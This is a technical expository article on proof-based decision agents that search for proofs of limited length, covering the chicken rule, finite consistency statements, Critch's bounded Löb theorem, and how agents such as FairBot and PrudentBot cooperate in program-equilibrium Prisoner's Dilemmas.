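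The method works only if PA proves each outcome equivalent to a formula built from the agent's actions and the provability operator □. It can handle predictors that search for proofs, and other players that do the same, such as one that cooperates when it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. It can't handle a universe whose payoff depends on whether an arbitrary program P halts.

The calculation gets stuck when the payoff depends on whether a program P halts. Let h stand for "P halts", and let U return 10 if A takes action 1 and P halts, and 5 otherwise. The tutorial's first agent takes action 1 exactly when PA proves that this yields 10, so a ↔ □(a → h). The solution is a ↔ □h, because □(□h → h) is equivalent to □h by Löb's theorem. The agent therefore takes action 1 exactly when PA proves that P halts. GL establishes this for all programs P at once, but it can't be used to determine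 whether PA proves h for a particular P, so the hardness proof still holds.

GL also lacks the quantifiers "for every" and "there is", and Arbital's *Provability logic* notes that adding them makes provability logic undecidable. An agent might, for example, cooperate only with opponents it can prove unexploitable, meaning that no program can defect against them while they cooperate. That condition quantifies over all programs, and Barasz and colleagues list the study of such agents as an open problem.

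A finite list of outcomes is also a restriction. Demski considered an agent that is unsure which program is its universe and assigns weights to all programs, much as Dai's original agent weighs its candidates. Its expected utility then has infinitely many possible values, so no finite set of boxes covers them. Demski suggested that the agent search for proofs for a limited time and take the action with the highest expected utility proved by then.

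## Replacing the oracle with a search of limited length

Proof-based UDT began with a limited search. Slepnev's 2010 agent was an ordinary program that always halts, and he and Nesov later introduced the oracle mostly to remove the arbitrary limit on proof length. An ordinary program cannot establish in general that S has no proof of a sentence, but it can rule out proofs up to a given length by checking all of them, because there are only finitely many. Between 2010 and 2012, members of LessWrong designed several agents that use such a search. The agents differ in which sentences they try to prove and in how they set the length limit.

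### Collecting every proof before choosing

The agent in *What a reduction of “could” could look like* has a fixed proof limit N and works in two steps.

1. Check every proof in S of length at most N, and list all the action-utility statements that these proofs establish.
2. Return the action from the statement with the highest utility.

A reader asked what A does if the list is empty, and Slepnev suggested returning zero or a random action. The reader had also worried that A might never halt in a Prisoner's Dilemma between two copies of itself, because U calls both copies. But A halts in every universe, because it only checks a finite number of proofs about U and never runs U.

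Suppose S is sound and, for some action b and utility v, proves "A()=b implies U()=v" within the length limit. Then A is guaranteed a utility of at least v.

*Proof.* The list contains this statement, so the highest utility on it, u, is at least v. Let a be the action paired with u. S is sound, so "A()=a implies U()=u" is true. A returns a, so it receives u.

In Newcomb's problem, N only has to be large enough for A to find the proof that taking the opaque box alone yields 1,000,000. A doesn't need to find out what taking both boxes yields. Spurious proofs cannot make A choose wrongly. If S proves "A()=1 implies U()=0" within the limit, A ignores this because the list has a higher utility for action 1. If S proved "A()=2 implies U()=2,000,000", A would take both boxes and receive 1,000, so S would have proved something false.

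Slepnev called the reason this works "very weird". A takes only one action, so the statements about all the others have false premises, and S could in principle derive a contradiction from such a premise. If S refuted A()=2 in a proof slightly shorter than N, a few more steps would prove "A()=2 implies U()=1,000,001". That utility is higher than A can get by taking the opaque box, so A would take action 2, contrary to what S had proved. So if S is sound, any proof that A doesn't take a particular action is either too long for the search or only a few steps short of the limit. Choosing the highest utility on a complete list therefore serves the same purpose as the chicken rule, for proofs up to a length of about N.

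For this agent, S only needs to be consistent, provided that U halts. A and U are then ordinary programs whose runs S can trace, so S proves what each returns. If S also proved a wrong utility for the action A takes, it would contradict itself. The oracle agent needs a stronger assumption because S cannot trace its run.

The guarantee depends on A checking every proof up to the limit before it chooses, whatever it finds along the way. If A stopped as soon as it had one utility for each action, a spurious proof could make it take 5 instead of 10, as in the earlier example, because it might not yet have found the natural statement about 10. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* describes the same danger in a search without a limit, which may stop at a "silly" statement before it reaches the serious one.

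Stopping early also makes an agent harder for other players to reason about. In the discussion of the 2010 post, Nesov suggested an agent for the Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates as soon as it proves that cooperating yields higher utility than defecting. Slepnev replied that if one player, Bob, can stop early, the other player, Alice, has to prove that Bob will reach a particular proof before he stops. If Bob always completes his search, she only has to prove that he will find that proof.

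An agent can stop early without losing the guarantee if it considers one outcome at a time, starting with the best. The agent in *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* does this. It is modal UDT with a limit on its proof search in place of the oracle. For each outcome, it looks for a proof that some action leads to that outcome, and takes the action as soon as it finds one. If it finds no proof for any outcome, it takes both boxes. By the time it acts, it has already searched up to the limit for proofs of every better outcome.

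The weak point of all these searches is the choice of N. In Slepnev's universe with the long computation, the natural proof for action 2 may be longer than N. A may then prove only that action 1 yields 5, and take action 1. The guarantee still holds, but only with v equal to 5.

One commenter suggested that an agent that cannot complete the proofs it needs could also use statements of the form "X and A()=a together imply U()=u", where X is an unproved assumption. The agent would give a utility less weight the longer its X was. Slepnev pointed out that X could be "false", which is very short and implies every utility.

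### Proving a lower bound on the utility

In January 2012, a LessWrong user called Karl proposed a variant in *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT*. Karl had noticed a problem with the oracle agent's last step, which compares utilities. Comparing whole numbers or fractions is easy, but comparing real numbers may be impossible. A program can specify a real number by computing ever closer approximations to it, and if two such numbers are equal, no finite number of approximations can prove it. For ordinary programs, a halting oracle can settle the question by determining whether a search for a difference would ever stop. It cannot do this for every program that itself calls the oracle, and U may be such a program.

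Real numbers also have no standard notation, so the description of a utility may depend on A's choice. Suppose a universe gives utility 10 for action 1, and let r be the number that equals 10 if A()=1 and 0 otherwise. S proves "A()=1 implies U()=r". But whether r is greater than 5 depends on what A does, so A cannot use r to decide.

Karl's agent avoids both problems by looking for a lower bound on each utility:

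1. For t time steps, search for proofs of statements of the form "A()=a implies U()≥u", where u is a fraction in its standard form.
2. Return the action with the highest u found.

The earlier proof of the guarantee still applies. If S is sound, any lower bound A has proved for the action it takes must be true. In Newcomb's problem, a large enough t lets A find the proof of "A()=1 implies U()≥1,000,000". A must then receive at least 1,000,000, which is possible only if it takes the opaque box alone.

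Nesov objected that if the best utility is irrational, no fraction is the highest provable bound. Karl answered that A does not need the highest one, because there is a fraction between any two different real numbers. If action 1 yields π and action 2 yields 3.1, it is enough to prove "A()=1 implies U()≥3.14". A must then receive at least 3.14, which action 2 cannot provide. Lower bounds can also help when all the utilities are whole numbers, because it may be much easier to prove that a complicated computation returns at least 10 than to find its exact value.

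Nesov still thought a time limit was the wrong criterion, because time might run out before the bounds were precise enough to separate two close utilities. He suggested that A prove a lower and an upper bound on each action's utility, and act once the intervals no longer overlap. If all the utilities are different, A would then always choose the best action.

Karl had tried intervals first and found that they fail. In Newcomb's problem, S might quickly prove A()≠1. This would imply that if A()=1, the utility lies in the interval from 0 to 0. A would also find the correct interval for taking both boxes, from 1,000 to 1,000. The intervals do not overlap, so A would take both boxes, and everything S had proved would be true.

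Intervals are unsafe because of their upper bounds. A rejects an action because its upper bound is low, and since A then does not take the action, a wrong upper bound never leads to a false conclusion. Lower bounds do not have this weakness if A picks the action with the highest one. A spurious lower bound that is too low does no harm, because A also finds the higher natural bound. If a lower bound that is too high were the highest on the list, A would take the action, and S would be unsound.

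Nesov replied that the chicken rule would protect the interval agent. He also argued that Karl's agent could fail no matter how long it searched. The search might produce an endless series of lower bounds for action 1 that approach 100 without reaching it, so action 1 would always lose to action 2. Karl pointed out that the agent goes through all the proofs of S, so if S proves a higher bound for action 1, the search reaches it after a finite time. Nesov accepted this and concluded that the trick was useful mainly because it makes the chicken rule unnecessary, although it requires a time limit that an agent with the rule doesn't need.

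For an ordinary program, this comparison favors Karl. Making intervals safe without a time limit requires the unlimited chicken rule, which no halting program can obey. Slepnev wondered whether an agent could avoid naming utilities by proving something like "if taking one box leads to some unknown utility, taking both leads to less". He thought this exact form would not work, and hoped for either a version that did or a proof that none could.

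### A chicken rule with a limit

In March 2012, Nesov described a finite version of the chicken rule. The rule only has to cover the proofs that A could find before it decides, so if we know the latest time at which A will decide, we know which proofs to cover.

Suppose the natural proofs for all the actions have length at most L. If A goes through the proofs in order of length, it will have a utility for every action by the time it has checked the proofs of length L. Nesov's agent can then work as follows, with M slightly larger than 2L:

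1. Check all proofs of length at most M. If one of them proves A()≠a for some action a, return a at once.
2. Go through the proofs in order of length until there is an action-utility statement for every action.
3. Return the action with the highest utility found in step 2.

Nesov calls step 1 the finite diagonal step. The reason for the number 2L is that a spurious proof and a natural proof about the same action combine into a refutation of that action. Take Newcomb's problem:

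- Suppose step 2 finds a proof of "A()=1 implies U()=0". Its length is at most L, because A stops searching by then.
- The natural proof of "A()=1 implies U()=1,000,000" also has length at most L.
- Write one proof after the other and add the remark that U() cannot be both 0 and 1,000,000. The result is a proof of A()≠1 that is only a few steps longer than 2L.
- Step 1 covers proofs of this length, so A has already returned an action that S proves it does not take. If S is sound, this is impossible.

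So step 2 finds only the natural utilities. For example, if the natural proofs take at most 1,000 symbols and the extra steps take 50, a limit of 2,050 is enough.

This agent halts, so it cannot obey the unlimited chicken rule. S does prove A()≠2, but only by a proof longer than M. If a shorter proof existed, A would have found it in step 1 and returned 2, the action S proves it does not take. Tracing A's run gives a proof longer than M, because that proof records the search through all the proofs up to length M.

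The 2010 agent may list wrong utilities for actions it rejects. Nesov's agent lists the natural utility for every action and can stop at the first statement it finds for each. He considered this the same guarantee that the oracle provides, except that it requires knowing L. This is a considerable drawback, because someone has to put an upper bound on the length of the natural proofs before writing the agent, and the obvious way to do so is to find the proofs, which already show which action is best. The agent is more useful if a single generous value of L covers many universes.

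A commenter called endoself also pointed out that the limit M is part of A's code, so changing M can change the length of proofs about A, and therefore L. Nesov agreed that this could happen, although it does not in his example. The agent needs a value of L that is still an upper bound after the programmer uses it to set M.

How serious this is depends on whether the natural proofs only quote A's code or also trace its run. If they only quote the code, doubling M adds just one binary digit to each copy, so a large enough M will exceed twice the new L. But if a proof has to trace A's run, it must include A's search through all the proofs up to M. The proof is then longer than M, so no limit is enough. This can happen in universes whose payoff depends on how long A takes to decide, such as those with weak predictors.

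### An agent that sets its own limit

Later in March 2012, Slepnev published an agent that finds L by itself. It looks for utilities first and applies the chicken rule afterwards:

1. Go through the proofs of S, without any limit, until there is at least one proof of an action-utility statement for every action.
2. Let L be the length of the longest proof found in step 1. Search all proofs shorter than 10^L for a proof of A()≠a, for any action a. If there is one, return a.
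3. Otherwise, return the action with the highest utility found in step 1.

In Slepnev's example, action 1 yields 5 and action 2 yields 10. Suppose step 1 finds the spurious statement "A()=2 implies U()=0". Then L is at least the length of that statement's proof, and probably greater than the length of U's code, because a proof must at least include the statement it proves. In a universe this simple, the natural proof of "A()=2 implies U()=10" is far shorter than 10^L. As in Nesov's argument, combining the two proofs gives a proof of A()≠2 that is also shorter than 10^L. Step 2 therefore finds a proof that A does not take some action, and A takes that action. This cannot happen if S is sound, so step 1 found only natural utilities and A takes action 2.

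More generally, let K be the length of the longest natural proof and c the length of the steps needed to combine two conflicting proofs. The agent is safe whenever L + K + c < 10^L. Slepnev concluded that the agent also solves Newcomb's problem and the symmetric Prisoner's Dilemma.

If S is sound, step 2 never finds anything. A must still run it, because an agent without step 2 would be a different program, and S might have short proofs about that program that it doesn't have about A. A adopts the first statements it finds, and step 2 ensures that any proof of a conflicting statement is much longer.

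A reader asked why the limit in step 2 has to grow so fast, and suggested L+1. That limit is enough to rule out a spurious proof that first establishes A()≠2 and then infers a utility from it. A proof is a sequence of sentences, so the part that ends with A()≠2 is itself a proof, and is shorter than L. Slepnev agreed that L+1 should work in practice. He had chosen a fast-growing function partly for reassurance and partly because it makes it easier to prove things about the agent.

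The larger limit matters if a spurious proof reaches its conclusion in some other way. In the earlier example of an agent that pictures a number before choosing it, the proof derives a contradiction from what the agent pictures, without ever stating that the agent will not choose 10. Only by combining this proof with the natural one does S refute the action. The faster the limit grows, the longer the natural proof can be:

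| Limit in step 2 | Spurious proofs that the agent avoids |
|---|---|
| L+1 | Those that first prove A()≠a |
| 10L | Also all others, if the natural proof is shorter than about 9L |
| 10^L | Also all others, if the natural proof is shorter than about 10^L |

The larger limit also addresses Nesov's earlier concern that two conflicting statements may have proofs of similar length. With a limit of 10^L, the shortest proof of one is much longer than that of the other.

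The agent can fail if a spurious proof is exponentially shorter than the natural one. If L is 1,000, the natural proof would need about 10^1000 symbols. Slepnev expected that someone could construct such a universe on purpose, but he had not found one. The universe with the long computation, which he published a few days later, does not defeat the new agent, because its spurious proof works by showing that the agent takes action 1, and step 2 looks for such proofs. A function that grows faster than 10^L would protect the agent against greater differences in length, but only up to some limit.

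This agent may also fail to halt, because step 1 has no limit. In the earlier example, the universe U runs a program P before it returns a utility. If P runs forever, U never returns, so a sound S cannot prove a utility for the action that A takes, and A never finishes step 1. In the same universe, the 2010 agent finds no action-utility statements within its limit and returns its default action.

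### What the agent gains and loses

All of these agents are ordinary programs, so a programmer could write any of them out in full, and another program could run it to determine its output. But the agent's choice depends on something that U and S do not determine, such as the 2010 agent's proof limit.

For a particular universe, we can often find the natural proofs and set the limit high enough to include them. But no program can compute a sufficient limit for every universe. In the universe that runs P first, the natural proofs have to show that P halts. Suppose a program could compute, from the code of U, a length that covers these proofs whenever they exist. We could then solve the halting problem by searching for a proof that P halts, up to that length, and concluding that P runs forever if we found none. The 10^L agent needs a function instead of a fixed limit, but the code of U does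 not specify that function either.

A bounded agent's choice also depends on how the programmer writes U. The oracle agent makes the same choice in two universes if S proves them equivalent, however long the proof is, but a bounded agent may choose differently if that proof is too long. Suppose the natural proof of an action's utility takes 1,000 symbols for one version of U, and the proof that a scrambled version is equivalent takes a million. The agent may then need a proof of about a million symbols to find the same utility in the scrambled version, which may exceed its limit.

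Slepnev did not think this was a serious defect. Programs without input count as equivalent if they return the same value. When A takes 10 in the choice between 5 and 10, U is therefore equivalent to a program that returns 10 without calling A. A's action matters in only one of these universes, so he did not want a decision theory to treat them as the same problem. This is a good reason to reject the most general kind of equivalence, but it is less convincing when one program is just a slower version of the same calculation.

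The greatest practical obstacle is how long the search takes. The simplest method is to generate every string up to the length limit and check whether it is a proof. There are about 7 × 10^240 strings of 100 bytes, and a computer that checked a billion billion strings a second would take about 2 × 10^215 years to check them all. The short program for Newcomb's problem is longer than 100 bytes even without A's code, and each additional byte multiplies the number of strings by 256.

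The chicken rule makes the search longer still. The table compares the designs for an L of only 100 bytes, leaving out the few extra steps in Nesov's limit:

| Search | Greatest proof length in bytes | Number of strings of that length |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 agent, with N equal to L | 100 | 7 × 10^240 |
| Nesov's finite diagonal step | 200 | 4 × 10^481 |
| Step 2 of Slepnev's 10^L agent | just under 10^100 | a number with about 2.4 × 10^100 digits |

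Nesov's limit roughly squares the number of strings, while Slepnev's makes it doubly exponential in L. A program could save time by generating only strings that follow the rules of S, but the number of proofs still grows exponentially with their length. The 10^L agent is computable because its search would eventually end, and it shows that an agent can do without the oracle in simple universes. But the search would take too long for anyone to run, even for Newcomb's problem.

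Slepnev suggested in 2010 that a more realistic agent might be a "listener", which accepts proofs from outside, for instance from books on game theory, instead of searching for them. Checking a given proof is fast, but his later example with Q shows that whoever selects the proofs can control such an agent's decisions. An exhaustive search prevents anyone from making that selection, which is part of the reason it takes so much computation.

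Another way to save time is to construct a particular proof directly. Q takes exponential time because it goes through all the proofs in order, and Slepnev asked whether it could instead assemble its self-referential proof from the steps of Löb's theorem. The commenter gRR sketched a program that would do this, in which Q's output contains a proof that that output is valid. The length of such a proof matters for a bounded agent, but the ordinary form of Löb's theorem doesn't limit it. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version of the theorem that limits proof length.

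## How self-reference changes when proofs have a maximum length

A consistent system S can never prove that a sentence has no proof in S, but it can prove that a sentence has no proof of at most n symbols, by checking every candidate. So, unlike the agent with an oracle, an agent with a proof limit needs facts about its own search that S can prove, but the proofs may be longer than the limit.

### Finite consistency statements

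Let Con(n) be the finite consistency statement "no proof in S of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction". If S is consistent, it proves Con(n) for each particular n, but it does not prove that Con(n) holds for every n, because that would be a proof of its own consistency.

A proof that goes through all the candidates is exponentially long. In 1979 the logician Harvey Friedman asked whether S has much shorter proofs. Pudlák (2016), in *Incompleteness in the finite domain*, gives bounds in both directions:

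- The shortest proof of Con(n) has at least n^ε symbols, for some ε greater than 0 that depends on S. Friedman proved this.
- If S is PA or standard set theory, it has a proof of Con(n) whose length is at most polynomial in n. Pudlák proved this in the 1980s.

The lower bound comes from a finite version of Gödel's argument. It uses a sentence D(n) that means "I have no proof of at most n symbols". If D(n) had such a proof, S could also prove that this proof exists, which would refute D(n). The proof and the refutation together would form a contradiction whose length is polynomial in n. So if S is consistent, D(n) is true and every proof of it has more than n symbols. But S can derive D(n) by a short proof from the statement that no contradiction of that length exists, so any proof of this consistency statement must also have nearly n symbols.

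The upper bound relies on S being able to define truth for sentences of limited complexity, though not for all its own sentences. Every sentence in a proof of n symbols falls within such a limit. S can then show that the axioms are true, that each rule of inference preserves truth, and that 0=1 is not true, so no proof of n symbols ends in 0=1.

Con(n) takes only about log n symbols to write, because n can be in binary. The lower bound is therefore exponential in the length of the sentence, as *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) notes. The bound also gives another proof of Gödel's second theorem. If S proved that Con(n) holds for every n, substituting a particular n would prove Con(n) in about log n symbols, fewer than the lower bound allows. A stronger system that proves S consistent can use this substitution, so it needs only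 about log n symbols to prove each Con(n).

The reverse case, a weaker system reasoning about a stronger one, seems to be much harder. According to *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017), Pudlák conjectures that S has no polynomial proofs of the finite consistency of "S plus the axiom that S is consistent". If so, an agent that reasons in PA may find it very hard to predict an agent that searches for proofs in PA+1. Pudlák expects claims of this kind to be extremely difficult to prove. If S lacks polynomial proofs of the finite consistency of some sufficiently stronger system, then P≠NP, meaning that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find.

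The two bounds show how hard it is for S to prove an agent's choice. If S is sound, it has no proof of any length that the oracle agent returns 1 in Newcomb's problem. For Nesov's agent with the finite diagonal step, S does have one. Suppose this agent first searches for a proof of A()≠1 of at most M symbols, returning 1 if it finds one, and then does the same for action 2. S can rule out that the first search succeeds:

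1. Suppose A()≠1 has a proof of at most M symbols.
2. The agent finds it and returns 1. S can verify this from the agent's code and the proof, so A()=1 has a proof whose length is polynomial in M.
3. The two proofs together are a contradiction whose length is also polynomial in M.
4. By the corresponding finite consistency statement, no such contradiction exists.

S can prove the statement in line 4 using only polynomially many symbols. It can then rule out a proof of A()≠2 in the same way. Nesov's argument then shows that the agent finds only the natural utilities, so S proves A()=1. The length of the whole proof is polynomial in M, whereas a record of the agent's run is exponentially long. As before, the proof must also have more than about M symbols.

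### Rules for a box with a length

The sentence □ₙP means "P has a proof in S of at most n symbols". The usual rules for the box still hold, but they now say how long each proof may become. Critch states them in roughly this form:

| Without lengths | With lengths |
|---|---|
| If S proves P, then S proves □P | If P has a proof of at most n symbols, then □ₙP has a proof of at most E(n) symbols |
| □(P → Q) → (□P → □Q) | □ₘ(P → Q) → (□ₙP → □ᵣQ), where r = m + n + c |
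| □P → □□P | □ₙP → □ₑ□ₙP, where e = E(n) |

In the second row, the length of the combined proof is the sum of the two proofs' lengths plus a constant c for the final step. This constant does not depend on P or Q, because Critch's proof system can abbreviate long sentences.

E is a function large enough to make the first and third rows true. To prove that a proof exists, S has to encode the original proof and check each of its lines, so E(n) is larger than n. Critch thought it reasonable to expect E(n) to be at most a constant times n in practical theorem provers. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) avoid this assumption in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. They prove that E can be a polynomial of degree 16 for a specific extension of PA.

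Another rule is that if S proves "for every k, P(k)", then S can prove P(k) for a particular k in about lg k symbols, where lg is the logarithm to base 2. The proof of P(k) consists of the general proof and one more line that substitutes this k. The general proof has a fixed length, and the added line grows only with the number of binary digits of k.

### Why limiting the box is not enough

Simply replacing □ with □ₙ in Löb's theorem gives a false statement. For every sentence P and every particular n, S proves □ₙP → P. If P has a proof of at most n symbols, S proves P. If it doesn't, S can check all the candidates and prove ¬□ₙP. The implication follows in both cases. The modified theorem would then imply that S proves every sentence, including 0=1.

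The bounded theorem therefore has to account for the length of the proof of □ₙP → P. A proof that checks every candidate proof is far longer than n. But if P says that a program performs some action, and the program performs it as soon as it finds a proof of P, then S can prove the implication from a few lines of the program's code. Löb's argument then works, provided n is large enough.

Slepnev gave an example in 2010, writing as Cousin it in *AI cooperation in practice*. The program knows its own source code and searches for proofs about its own output, up to a fixed limit:

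```
def main():
    for x in [1, 2, 3]:
        if provable("main()=x", nmax):
            return x
    return 0
```

The program returns 1 if `nmax` is large enough. Let L be a sentence that S proves equivalent to "if L has a proof of at most n symbols, then main()=1", for some n well below `nmax`. The diagonal lemma supplies such a sentence. S can now reason as follows:

1. Suppose L has a proof of at most n symbols. A few more steps turn it into a proof of the implication that L is equivalent to.
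2. S can also prove that L has such a proof, which takes up to E(n) symbols. This is the premise of the implication.
3. Joining the two proofs gives a proof of main()=1. If it has at most `nmax` symbols, the program finds it and returns 1.
4. So if L has a proof of at most n symbols, then main()=1. This is what L states, so S has proved L.
5. If lines 1 to 4 fit into n symbols when written out in full, L does have a proof of at most n symbols. By line 4, main()=1.

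If S is sound, the program really does return 1. Slepnev's own version has twelve steps and six increasing limits, all below `nmax`.

The lengths cause trouble at line 2. In the proof without limits, □L implies □□L and nothing more needs checking. Here, proving □ₙL in S takes more than n symbols, so `nmax` must be larger than n. At line 5, an argument containing both numbers must fit into n symbols. It can, because the numbers only have to be written down, and the argument doesn't have to run through all the proofs they allow. Raising a limit from a million to a billion adds about ten binary digits each time the limit appears in the argument.

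The same argument does not work in S for main()=2. The program returns 2 only if its search for a proof of main()=1 fails, so S would first have to prove that the search fails. If the program searched for a proof of main()=2 first, it would return 2.

Slepnev used the same method for a Prisoner's Dilemma between two programs that read each other's source code. Each program cooperates if it finds a proof that both will return the same value, and otherwise defects. If both proof-length limits are large enough, both programs find such a proof and cooperate. Their code, limits and formal systems may differ, as long as both formal systems are strong enough.

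### Critch's parametric theorem

Slepnev's argument covers one program at a time and requires only that the program's limits grow fast enough. Critch turned this into a general theorem with an explicit growth condition. One function outgrows another if it eventually exceeds every constant multiple of the other.

**Parametric bounded Löb theorem.** Let p(k) be a formula with one free variable k. Let f be a computable function that outgrows E(C·lg k) for every constant C. If S proves "for every k, □ₘp(k) → p(k), where m = f(k)", then there is a number k̂ such that S proves "for every k greater than k̂, p(k)".

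The theorem excludes the trivial implications because a single proof has to cover every k. That proof has a fixed length, while the limit f(k) grows. If E is linear, f(k) = (lg k)² grows fast enough. If E is a polynomial of degree 16, f(k) = k also grows fast enough, but ignoring constants, it doesn't finally overtake (lg k)^16 until k is about 3 × 10^32.

Critch's proof follows Löb's. It uses a function g that grows faster than lg k but slowly enough that f(k) outgrows E(g(k)). A proof is short if it has at most g(k) symbols, and ψ(k) is a formula that S proves equivalent to "if ψ(k) has a short proof, then p(k)".

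1. Suppose ψ(k) has a short proof. About lg k more symbols turn it into a proof of the implication that ψ(k) is equivalent to.
2. In at most E(g(k)) symbols, S proves that ψ(k) has a short proof, which is the premise of the implication.
3. Joining the two gives a proof of p(k) with about g(k) + E(g(k)) symbols. For large k this is less than f(k), so the theorem's hypothesis yields p(k).
4. So for all large k, if ψ(k) has a short proof, then p(k). By the definition of ψ(k), S has now proved ψ(k) for all large k.
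5. The proof up to this point has a fixed length. Substituting a particular k gives a proof of ψ(k) with about lg k symbols, which is less than g(k) for large k. So ψ(k) has a short proof, and p(k) follows from line 4.

The growth condition makes room for both line 3 and line 5. S must also be able to prove that f outgrows the other functions, because S has to carry out these comparisons of length itself. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, calls on mathematicians to establish this requirement, "internal domination", for a specific system.

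Duclaux and colleagues prove the case f(k) = k for their extension of PA, and Lean, a program for writing and checking proofs, has verified every step. The Lean proof is about 159,000 lines long, mostly written by language models. About 96,000 of those lines prove the third rule for the box, with a polynomial of degree 16 as the bound. This weaker bound is enough because the argument applies E only to proofs that are very short compared with k.

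### FairBot with and without a limit

Critch applied the theorem to FairBot, an agent for the Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. In the version with a limit, C stands for cooperating and D for defecting:

```
def FairBot(k, opponent):
    if provable("opponent cooperates with FairBot(k)", k):
        return C
    return D
```

Suppose FairBot plays against a copy of itself with the same k. Each copy cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will cooperate, so it seems that neither will find one and both will defect. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, and all of them either expected defection or gave an invalid argument for cooperation.

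If k is tiny, the copies defect, because no relevant proof fits into, say, ten symbols. Let p(k) be the sentence "FairBot(k) cooperates with its copy". If p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, FairBot(k) finds it and cooperates. This follows from the code, so S proves "for every k, □ₖp(k) → p(k)". By Critch's theorem with f(k) = k, there is a k̂ such that both copies cooperate whenever k is greater than k̂.

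The same theorem can also produce mutual defection. CupodBot, short for "cooperate unless proof of defection", defects only if it finds a proof that its opponent defects. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) first matches it with a program that always defects. CupodBot finds no proof and cooperates when proofs are limited to 10 characters, but it finds one and defects when the limit is a billion. Two copies of CupodBot with a large limit also defect against each other, because a proof that they defect would make them do so.

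Duclaux and colleagues used a symmetry argument to settle what happens when FairBot meets CupodBot, which Löb's theorem does not determine. Exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other, and every proof in S into another proof of the same length. The two programs therefore take opposite actions if they have the same proof-length limit. FairBot cooperates only after proving that its opponent will cooperate, so if S is sound, it never cooperates with a defector. This means that FairBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, whatever the limit is.

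FairBot comes from a 2014 paper by Barasz and colleagues, whose version has no limit on proof length. Levine retells their proof that it cooperates with its copy. Let φ be the sentence "both FairBots cooperate". If PA proves φ, each FairBot finds the proof it needs and cooperates, so PA proves □φ → φ. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves φ. This argument is much shorter than the bounded one because it does not track proof lengths. But an ordinary program with an unlimited search would never halt against an opponent that always defects, whereas FairBot(k) reaches its limit and defects.

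The version with a limit can also cooperate with programs unlike itself. Critch proves that two agents cooperate if S can prove that each will cooperate when it finds a suitable proof that the other will. Their limits may differ, as long as both are large enough. Each agent must also extend its search by an amount that grows with the length of its opponent's code. The older method, in which a program cooperates only with exact copies of itself, fails if the two programs differ by even a comment.

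Neither Critch nor Duclaux and colleagues calculate the threshold k̂. It is finite, but nobody can use the theorem to set FairBot's limit without an estimate of it. Levine lists this as an open problem and suggests computing the smallest limit at which two given agents cooperate in a weak formal system.

### Proving that another search fails

Löb's theorem helps when an agent acts on a proof that it finds. Sometimes one agent must instead prove that another agent will search for a proof and find none. S can prove this for any fixed length limit, but the proof may itself be longer than that limit.

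Duclaux and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a program called AntiBot, which searches for a proof of at most k symbols that it defects against itself. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. If S is sound, AntiBot finds no proof and defects, because finding one would make it cooperate, and the proved sentence would be false. S can prove that the search fails and so that AntiBot defects, but this proof must be longer than k symbols, or AntiBot would have found it.

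This can make the outcome of a simple game unknown. CupodTrollBot defects if it proves within k symbols that its opponent's code is identical to CupodBot's, and otherwise cooperates. Against FairBot(k), its search fails and it cooperates. FairBot(k) will cooperate too if it can prove within k symbols that CupodTrollBot cooperates, but this requires proving that a search with limit k fails. If proofs could be any length, FairBot would defect, because a consistent S cannot prove that the search fails. With the length limits, nobody knows whether FairBot(k) cooperates.

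Duclaux and colleagues trace the difficulty to finite consistency statements. If FairBot(k) found the proof it needs, S would prove Con(n) in about n symbols, for an n only slightly below k. Whether S has such short proofs is an open problem, and the known bounds do not settle it even for proof systems where they nearly meet. For systems with a rule for naming an object once its existence is proved, Pudlák reports a lower bound of about n/(log n)² symbols. If such a system has finitely many axioms, the upper bound is a constant times n.

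Duclaux and colleagues determine the outcomes of 69 of the 78 pairings among twelve programs, for sufficiently large limits. The other nine depend on whether certain proofs fit within the limits. In their main text, they analyze equilibria assuming that these proofs do not fit, and they repeat the analysis assuming that they do.

The same question arises for PrudentBot, another agent from the 2014 paper. It cooperates if it can prove both that its opponent cooperates with it and that its opponent defects against a program that always defects. The second condition lets PrudentBot exploit programs that cooperate with everyone. To show that FairBot meets this condition, PrudentBot must prove that FairBot's search fails. The unlimited PrudentBot checks the condition in PA+1, which is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent.

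The bounded PrudentBot of Duclaux and colleagues checks both conditions in the same proof system as FairBot. It cooperates with FairBot if the proof that FairBot's search fails fits within PrudentBot's length limit. Otherwise both defect. A programmer could instead let a bounded agent check the second condition in a stronger system. By the substitution argument for finite consistency, the proof would then need only about log k symbols.

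### What carries over from the oracle agents

When MIRI announced Critch's result, it reported that some readers had objected to halting oracles and doubted that all the results would hold for finite computations. The results that depend on finding a proof carry over most directly, including the harmful ones. For example, Slepnev's program Q supplies an agent with a spurious proof. By Critch's theorem, Q still finds such a proof when it searches only proofs of up to k symbols, for every large enough k, so limiting proof length does not protect the agent from Q.

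Duclaux and colleagues prove a similar result for DIMCID, a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, you will defect". A proof of that sentence makes DIMCID defect, which makes "I cooperate" false and the whole sentence true. By the bounded Löb theorem, S proves the sentence for every opponent once the limit is large enough. DIMCID therefore defects even against a program that always cooperates, although Critch and colleagues had expected it to cooperate in that case. In *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, Critch notes that another program, IndignationBot, also defects against everyone, with or without a limit, and concludes that infinite computing resources do not cause such behavior.

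The earlier guarantees for bounded agents do not depend on Löb's theorem, with or without lengths.

No one has proved that the general method for predicting agents with provability logic works for bounded agents. In 2022, Critch and colleagues were unsure whether existing results were enough to establish bounded versions of all the agents that Barasz and colleagues and later authors had studied with this logic. One difficulty arises at world 0, where □⊥ is true. S cannot refute □⊥, but for each n it can refute □ₙ⊥ by proving its negation, Con(n). If such a refutation fits within a bounded agent's limit, the agent may act differently from the oracle agent.

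A 2023 LessWrong discussion went further than these results. It was about a post that had rediscovered the chicken rule for programs with an oracle. A commenter replied that the rule is unnecessary in provability logic, and that the result also holds without an oracle, by a version of Löb's theorem for bounded proofs. Another participant welcomed this because the oracle had felt like a bit of a cheat.

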